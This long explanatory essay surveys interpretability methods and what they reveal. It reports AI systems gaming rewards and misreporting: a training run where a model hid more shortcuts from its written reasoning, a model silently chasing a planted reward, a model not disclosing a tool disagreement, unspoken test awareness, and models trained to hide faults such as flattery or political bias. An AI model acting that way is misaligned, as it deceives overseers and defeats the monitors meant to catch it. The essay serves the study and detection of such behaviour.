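One way to test this is to plant a clue that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes and the text never mentions the clue, the text has left out something that mattered. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from Anthropic. When asked for a random odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave one. When its instructions also included a line of code showing that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always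 gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

The result changed with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The model also answered with little more than a number, so it had little room to explain itself. The example is therefore more useful for illustrating how such a test works than for estimating how often models omit things.

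Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives better evidence on how omissions can increase, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Some models learn to take shortcuts in training, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

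| | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was misbehaving more and writing about it less, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned about 89 of them. If shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them in its solutions, it later took 126 and mentioned about 80, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. This calculation is rough, because signs of shortcuts don't give an exact count, but it suggests that the drop in vocabulary greatly overstated the drop in candour. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, apparently in fewer or less obvious words.

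In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts at a steady rate. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but with only one small run of each kind, other differences between the runs could also explain the result.

This result is very bad for warranted trust, because the reasoning looked better as the model got worse. Still, a monitor reading the text could have caught up to 89% of the shortcuts before the penalty took effect, and 64% afterwards. An admission in the reasoning is a good reason to distrust the model, but silence is a weaker reason to trust it, especially if training has rewarded silence. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at this, but nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark that measures this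 skill did not yet exist.

### Information a model may not use

Researchers can use a probe to test what information a model's activations contain, without relying on the model's own account of itself. They might train one to predict from the X-ray model's activations whether a patient is over 65. Most probes are weighted sums, so they can compute little on their own. If a probe works on new data, the activations contain the information in some form.

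But the network may do nothing with it. Suppose one activation, a, records signs of disease in the lung and another, b, records the patient's age, and that the rest of the network computes

output = 3a + 0b

A probe that reads b will identify older patients perfectly, but setting b to zero will not change the output, which doesn't depend on b. A probe might also seem to detect age by reading a instead of b, if most of the older patients in the examples had diseased lungs. That probe would fail on healthy 80-year-olds.

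Whether it matters that a probe may detect information the model doesn't use depends on the task. The probe that Smith and colleagues trained to detect harmful prompts only had to flag them, which can be useful even if the model doesn't use the same information. A developer who wants to know why the model refused a request needs evidence that it does. The standard check is to change the activations along the direction the probe reads, see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, and compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Even then, the direction may represent more than one concept, as Anthropic's researchers worried when they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests.

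A null result from a probe is also hard to interpret, because the network could lack the information or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

### Tracing a single answer

Circuit tracing is an attempt to follow the computation from input to output, so it comes closest to what people who aim at understanding want. For a single prompt and response, the researcher uses gradients to estimate how much each feature from a sparse autoencoder or similar network contributed to the response. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from features of the prompt through intermediate features to the output.

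Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to explain a case of misreporting. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed. This could have been deception, since the model's instructions told it to report results accurately.

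The graph showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, before it called the tool, so the model had apparently done the sum itself. Its answer drew on both that early result and the tool's output, but the early result had more influence. A developer who knows this can predict that the model will misreport a tool's output mainly on problems it can solve without the tool. A heat map over the words of the prompt would not have revealed this.

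The estimates in a graph still need checking. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, but removing a feature is a large change, so researchers have to alter the features and see whether the output responds as the graph predicts. Faults in the features also make the graph less reliable. Sparse autoencoders miss some concepts unpredictably, and even an important step can't appear in the graph if it has no feature. Google DeepMind's researchers also found sparse autoencoders less useful than probes for detecting a concept chosen in advance.

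Attribution graphs also take work to read. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders produce complex objects that trained researchers must carefully interpret. The doctor could not use an attribution graph, and even a specialist learns from each graph only how the model handled one prompt.

### Turning activations into sentences

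Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, are meant to remove that work by describing activations in plain English. Each consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, the error is the average of

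‖h − R(z)‖²

The idea is that if one can rebuild the activation from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction scores between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

That formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two networks could in principle end up using a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases. They also tested for a code by shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

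To test whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour, the researchers edited them. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbaliser's text suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then ran the original and edited text through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at the end of the first line. When this addition was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually ended with "mouse" or "house". They estimated the success rate at roughly half, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in a house of a cat.

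That test has a weakness, because inserting anything about mice might make a model write "mouse". The odd-number experiment was a better test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, which then implied that even numbers would lose points. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and randomly pushing the activations had less effect. The edit contained no odd numbers, so the description had apparently captured something the model was using to choose.

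The method has also led researchers to faults they could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker, well before the model switched languages and before the prompt contained any plausible hint. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

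#### Does the model know it is a test?

The most important use so far is detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so in writing. Researchers can't look up what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure differed as expected between evaluations and ordinary use. They generated descriptions at 50 random points in each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. In ten of 16 standard evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, or two out of 50, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.

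The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the test questions to sound like real requests, the measure fell or stayed level on all 11 evaluations they tried. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the descriptions reflect something about the model's state.

The measure is weaker evidence of how much the model is aware of being tested. It counts a response as aware if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so small errors add up. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of responses would be wrongly counted as aware. The measure can also undercount. In a test where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, it wrote openly about being in a test more often than the descriptions detected it, perhaps because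 the 50 points described missed the relevant sentences in responses thousands of words long. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate what the model believes.

#### False descriptions

The descriptions often contain clearly false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby points in the text were more reliable than those that appeared once.

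Training leaves these errors alone because a wrong detail can still help the reconstructor. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still conveys "Korean history". Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a single description were false.

All of these checks compare claims about the passage with the passage itself, which is not possible for claims about the model's intentions. A researcher who finds that a description includes an invented chronicle has reason to doubt it when it mentions deception. In the rigged tool case, references to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, and the researchers took them as a sign that it had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. That reading is sensible, but it rested partly on the attribution graph.

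The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It might detect signs of a test and add that the model being studied is suspicious, because suspicion would be a natural next thought. A probe is too simple to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the most worrying possibility, and concede that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given claim. Without other evidence, the reader therefore has to trust two opaque models, the verbaliser and the one it describes.

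The results depend on which layer of the network the researchers choose. Replacing the activation outright with an edited one had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools could find it.

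The method takes a lot of computing power, which limits who can use it and how. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so it is impractical to describe every point in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, whereas a probe can run on everything the model does. Anthropic has released its code and autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can at least try the method on those.

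### Matching methods to aims

Sanchez and Yu complain that researchers test interpretation methods on a handful of examples but would expect a new classifier to be tested on dozens of datasets. Natural language autoencoders have been tested in more varied ways than most methods, yet their developers still advise using them to form hypotheses and then confirming those hypotheses with other methods. This approach suits most interpretation methods, because those whose output is easiest to read tend to be the hardest to verify.

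| Method | For warranted trust | For understanding | Check it needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Can reveal that a model relies on the wrong part of an input | Which parts of one input mattered | Randomise the weights; alter the highlighted parts and the rest | Anyone can look at a map, but developers have to test the method |
| Inherently interpretable model | Lets experts compare the actual rules with good practice | The whole calculation, if it is short enough | See whether people can predict its outputs and whether the rules survive retraining | Experts in the subject, on problems that simple rules can handle |
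| Written reasoning | An admission justifies distrust; silence justifies little trust | Steps the model wrote down and may have used | Plant clues and see whether it mentions them; find out whether training penalised the text | Anyone who can follow the subject, and automated monitors |
| Probe | Warns of one known property at a measured error rate | Whether information is present, but not how the model uses it | Test on unfamiliar data; change the activations and watch the behaviour | Developers with access to activations and labelled examples |
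| Circuit tracing | Can show whether the model reached a particular answer in an acceptable way | Intermediate steps behind one response | Alter the features and compare the result with the graph's prediction | Trained researchers with access to the network |
| Natural language autoencoder | Raises suspicions worth following up, but is too error-prone to justify trust alone | Hypotheses about what the model represents at one point | Compare claims with the input, look for repetition, and confirm with another method | Anyone can read the text; running it takes access to activations and a lot of computing power |

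## Can people understand models as large as today's

Circuit tracing covers one answer at a time, and a natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time. To understand a whole model, researchers need parts whose meaning stays the same across inputs, so that what they learn from one answer applies to others. The obvious candidates are neurons, the units that each produce one of the network's activations, and a large language model can have a million or more of them.

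In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that made interpreting neurons look hopeless. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

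### More concepts than neurons

A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to research quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Someone who sees only that it is active can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

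The leading explanation was a theory called superposition. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, as Astral Codex Ten puts it. A network can represent more if each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, have to represent three concepts:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

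A later part of the network checks for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adding the products. When only a cat is present, this gives 1 for the cat and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the cat. When a cat and a car appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the check gives about 0.5 for each and nothing for the boat. When all three appear, the activations cancel out and the network detects nothing. Packing concepts this way works only if few of them occur at once.

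This makes the network hard for researchers to interpret, because the first neuron responds to all three concepts. Researchers also learn almost nothing about two concepts from the fact that they share a neuron, since the network could have arranged them in many other ways that worked just as well. Sparse autoencoders were developed largely to separate the concepts in such mixtures.

But a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several concepts, doesn't prove that a network is using superposition, which means representing more concepts than it has neurons. The two terms are often treated as synonyms, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, a network with two neurons might represent a cat as (0.7, 0.7) and a car as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are as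 many neurons as concepts, and the concepts don't interfere with each other.

### Parts that cover for one another

Even a part with a clear meaning can be hard to study. Researchers usually find out what a part does by disabling it and watching the output, but other parts may compensate, which is known as self-repair.

In an invented example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and gives "Paris" a score of 10. One part of the model contributes 4 of those points. When researchers disable that part, a later part that had contributed nothing adds 3, so the score falls only to 9. They conclude that the first part contributes 1 instead of 4. Disabling both parts would reveal the mistake, because the score would fall to 6. But a network with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000 pairs to test, and three parts might also compensate for one another.

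Self-repair makes it harder still to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, which Nanda already doubted that researchers could do.

### The argument from complexity

A model might also be too big to explain. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for the website AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They point out that models often behave mostly the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

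An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been much smaller. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

An explanation can be useful without being able to replace what it explains, so a short explanation of a model is only weak evidence that a small model could do the same job. For example, "This part stores the capitals of countries" is useful, but it could not replace the part. People also don't need to hold a whole explanation in mind at once, just as an engineer doesn't need to memorise every drawing of an aircraft. The concern that short explanations miss rare cases is stronger, because this one would not reveal that the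 part has one capital wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2021 researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. When they switched to a different collection of texts, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on such work "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, a method they have used themselves, in which researchers read and change patterns of activity across many neurons. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025 is the kind of work they prefer.

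*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers the general argument by comparing the field with biology. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and Potts argues that a neural network should be much easier to understand because it is a closed, deterministic system that people built. The fact that people built it helps less than it might seem, because nobody chose the weights. But researchers can record every activation in a network and rerun an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a brain.

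### Networks with few connections

One way to avoid tangled neurons is to train a network in which they are less likely to form. Gao and other OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about as well.

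People can follow circuits of that size from start to finish. But the method requires training a special model, which takes much more compute to reach the same ability, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to understand an existing model. Matching quotation marks is also far simpler than deciding whether to deceive someone.

But ordinary models may be less tangled than researchers feared. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats a case study from earlier circuit tracing, using the model's own neurons instead of features learned by a second network, and gets similar results. The paper starts from the premise that neurons tend to be less interpretable than learned features but have practical advantages. For instance, researchers can follow neurons throughout training without having to fit a new set of features at each stage.

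### The cat, the car and the V

Cammarata goes much further. The essay, which caused a stir in October 2026, argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. For example, the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and the fronts of cars share, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026).

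With enough ingenuity, a person can find something in common between almost any two things, so an explanation of a neuron is worth more if it makes predictions, such as that a V on its own will activate the neuron and that a car photographed from an angle that hides the V will not.

The broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable when researchers first studied it. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added standard architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger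 network had several.

This is good evidence against one version of the theory. If a shortage of neurons had caused the tangle, a network of the same size should still have been tangled, and a smaller one should have been more so. It is weaker evidence that everything the network represents can be found by looking at single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found features in the early layers of the original network that were not apparent from single neurons. Calling something "easy to interpret" is also partly a personal judgement, and Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

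For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the essay counts these two "poles" separately.

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

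The shares depend on what the researcher counts as "one job", as a note in the essay acknowledges. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and regards it as one job with offshoots, though a stricter judge might count three jobs. Someone who had followed the neuron through training could explain all three responses, but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have predicted the last one.

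Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and benefits if customers believe that models can be understood. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to results from outside the company, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

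In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, is active in passages about password cracking and in passages about the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second, so what seem to be two unrelated jobs are the same one.

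In the cases the study sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact. A person can therefore interpret individual neurons, but has to find many of them to account for a single fact.

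### What a neuron's description predicts

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each, then tested what another model, the judge, could predict from the descriptions.

| Test | Compared with | Result |
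|---|---|---|
| Switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations | The intact model | Loss rises by 2.9% |
| Predict from the description whether a neuron will fire in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict a neuron's strong activations word by word and use them in place of the real ones | The most damage that a substitute could repair | 73% repaired |
| Write text that activates a neuron | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | Stronger |

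A 2.9% rise in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, may be more serious than it sounds. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warns that such figures mislead because developers need a great deal of computing power to reduce loss even slightly. He suggests asking how much less training would have produced an equally bad model. If ten times as much computing power lowered loss by 11%, to take an illustrative figure, a 2.9% rise would be like cutting the computing power by more than 40%. The strongest activations account for most of the model's performance, but the weak ones contribute too.

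The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison. A judge told that a neuron responds to Colorado can readily distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. A vaguer description, such as "American states", might do nearly as well, and only passages about other states, such as Utah or Nevada, would show that it is too broad. A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in 10 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on passages of both kinds. The judge will flag nine or ten of the passages where the neuron fires and about 500 where it doesn't.

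The third test is harder because it requires predicting, from the description, how strongly the neuron fires and at which words. If switching off a neuron does 10 units of damage, and the best possible substitute would repair 8 of them, a score of 73% means the predictions repaired nearly 6. That is impressive for a sentence or two of English. But the test replaces only one neuron at a time, and the errors could add up if researchers replaced all the neurons in a circuit.

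The fourth test comes closest to the definition of understanding as correct prediction about new cases, because the agents had to write text that the neuron had not processed before. The test shows that a description captures what a neuron responds to most, but not at what point the neuron stops responding.

None of these comparisons shows that neurons are special. A random mixture of neurons might also yield a description that predicts fairly well, because much of language follows patterns that are easy to name. Tigges and colleagues use random mixtures as a baseline when they analyse what neurons do, but they base their headline scores on comparisons with random text, the best possible substitute and ordinary text.

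The choice of texts also matters, as it did with BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of a model is useful if it predicts what happens in unfamiliar situations, and that an explanation should at least be more informative than reading the prompt. The blogger wants the descriptions tested on nonsense, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Developers most need to predict a model's behaviour on inputs like these, where a neuron's ordinary meaning may be a poor guide.

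### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

One admirer called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, but other researchers were much less impressed. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's report, Potts says that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture.

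These critics don't think the aim is foolish. Potts has urged AI researchers to be as ambitious as biologists, and Hilton is vice president of research at an organisation whose main agenda, according to *Returning to ARC*, is to find mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and use them to detect misaligned models.

Newsroom America does not say in its summary what Hilton's 0.01% is a percentage of. But "most neurons are legible" and "almost nothing is understood" could both be true, because researchers can know what the parts mean without knowing what they do together. Similarly, someone with a good French dictionary can look up nearly every word in a French contract and still not know who owes money to whom.

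An explanation of a model's behaviour can be wrong even when most of the neuron descriptions it relies on are accurate. Suppose 95% of neuron descriptions are accurate enough to rely on, and a behaviour depends on 200 neurons, so that one wrong description spoils the explanation. If the errors are independent, the whole explanation has a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about 0.0035%. In practice the odds are better, because many errors won't matter and researchers can test an explanation and correct it. Even so, the whole can score much lower than the parts, as low as the zero that every existing method got on Gao's strictest measures.

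Neurons are also only part of a language model. Attention heads sit between the layers of neurons and move information from one word to another, and a description of every neuron would not explain what the heads move or why. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

A small unexplained remainder is a larger problem for safety than for science. If 2% to 4% of poles remain unexplained in a model with a million neurons, that leaves 40,000 to 80,000 of them, and a mechanism that a developer would want to know about could easily be among them. For someone trying to understand how models usually work, Cammarata's figures are very good news if they hold up, because researchers could start directly on a model's own parts without first training a second network to translate them.

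### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In Goodfire's tests, AI agents write the descriptions and another model checks them. Software could therefore describe every neuron in a model without any person understanding the model. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn something new to them from a model.

The model was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers searched its activations for directions that corresponded to a plan of play. To find ideas that might be new to people, they kept only directions containing information missing from the activations produced by human games. They also required that each idea could improve another AI system's play. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each remaining idea.

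Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, among the highest ratings in the world. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four ideas, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain (points) |
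|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, but the test was small. Each round had 12 puzzles, or 16 for the fourth player, and the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles in the second round than in the first. Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24, a gain of 21 percentage points. Even if every puzzle were independent and both sets equally hard, the margin of error would be about 18 points. The sets may not have been equally hard, because the players were given different puzzles before and after. Some of the gain could also have come from practice, since no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

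The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a particular square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where a Black pawn could chase it away. The bishop would then retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's advance would have weakened the defence around Black's king. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained how White could use the advanced pawn in an attack. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on that idea beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

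The lessons did not teach every idea successfully. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards, where that move favoured space over winning back a pawn. Schut and colleagues think this idea may need more examples. They also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more. Those answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what the players had learned.

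The grandmasters learned about chess. A grandmaster who can explain why the bishop should provoke the pawn still doesn't know how the network arrived at the move, and is no better able to find a fault in the network. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn from models than that they can check them. It also relied on some of the best players alive, whom the researchers chose partly because they might be just able to grasp the new ideas.

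Chess is a favourable case in other ways, too. A player can test an idea on a new position within minutes. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an account of the work, points out that science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. Scientists would also want to explain their methods to colleagues, and it is hard to judge how completely the grandmasters could have explained theirs. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions before long that physicists can't understand. Krenn calls that prospect the "dystopia of future science", but thinks other tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow.

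## Does looking inside a model make audits more accurate

The grandmasters could show what they had learned by solving new puzzles. Researchers have devised a similar test, called an auditing game, for people who check AI models. One group trains a model to have a fault, such as a secret bias towards one country, and not to admit it. A second group, which doesn't know what the fault is, investigates the model and reports what it finds.

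Auditing games test understanding more fairly than the experiments in which volunteers accepted or rejected a model's answers. Those volunteers had a few minutes and usually little expertise, and anyone who already knew the subject could do well without learning anything about the model. An auditor is an expert or an AI agent and has to find out what the model tends to do. Knowing about X-rays or beer reviews won't reveal that. The experimenters also planted the fault themselves, so they can check the auditor's report against it.

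### One hidden goal

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a goal involving reward hacking and to conceal that goal. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing what the developers intended. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

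Four teams are too few to show which tools work, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to replay the game many times. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, but running many at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent agents with a 13% success rate would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but a person or another system would still have to identify which reports were right.

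Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one run, interpretability led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed. Because both mattered, the game can't show what looking inside the model adds by itself. Searching the training data can also turn up the texts that the experimenters used to plant the fault. Natural faults can leave evidence in the training data too, such as the badly translated prompts behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers, but outside auditors usually can't see that data.

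Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, allow a cleaner comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with them investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents without them, and could succeed without the model's training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the alternatives, which implies that those succeeded about 3% of the time. Reading the activations helped substantially, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs.

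### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A tool that finds one hidden goal may not find others. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many models. They took copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 faults. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

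The researchers planted each fault in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant displayed the fault, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that gave them examples of evasive answers to imitate or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. The 14 faults, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them make 56 models.

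The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run, it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. They tested 13 sets of tools, none of which included the training data, and ran the agent 16 times with each set on each audited model.

| Tools the agent could use | Runs in which it found the fault |
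|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and many samples of the model continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and many answers with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and transcripts from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

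The three most successful tools did not look inside the model. In each, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the answers. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

Five tools used the model's internals: two forms of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens shows which word the network would produce if its computation stopped at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training. Where the training against confessing was stronger, they lowered the success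 rate by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations.

Across all four groups, those changes roughly cancel out. But steering towards honesty did badly enough to lower the average. The other four internal tools averaged about three points better than conversation alone, which is a small gain to rely on with only 14 kinds of fault.

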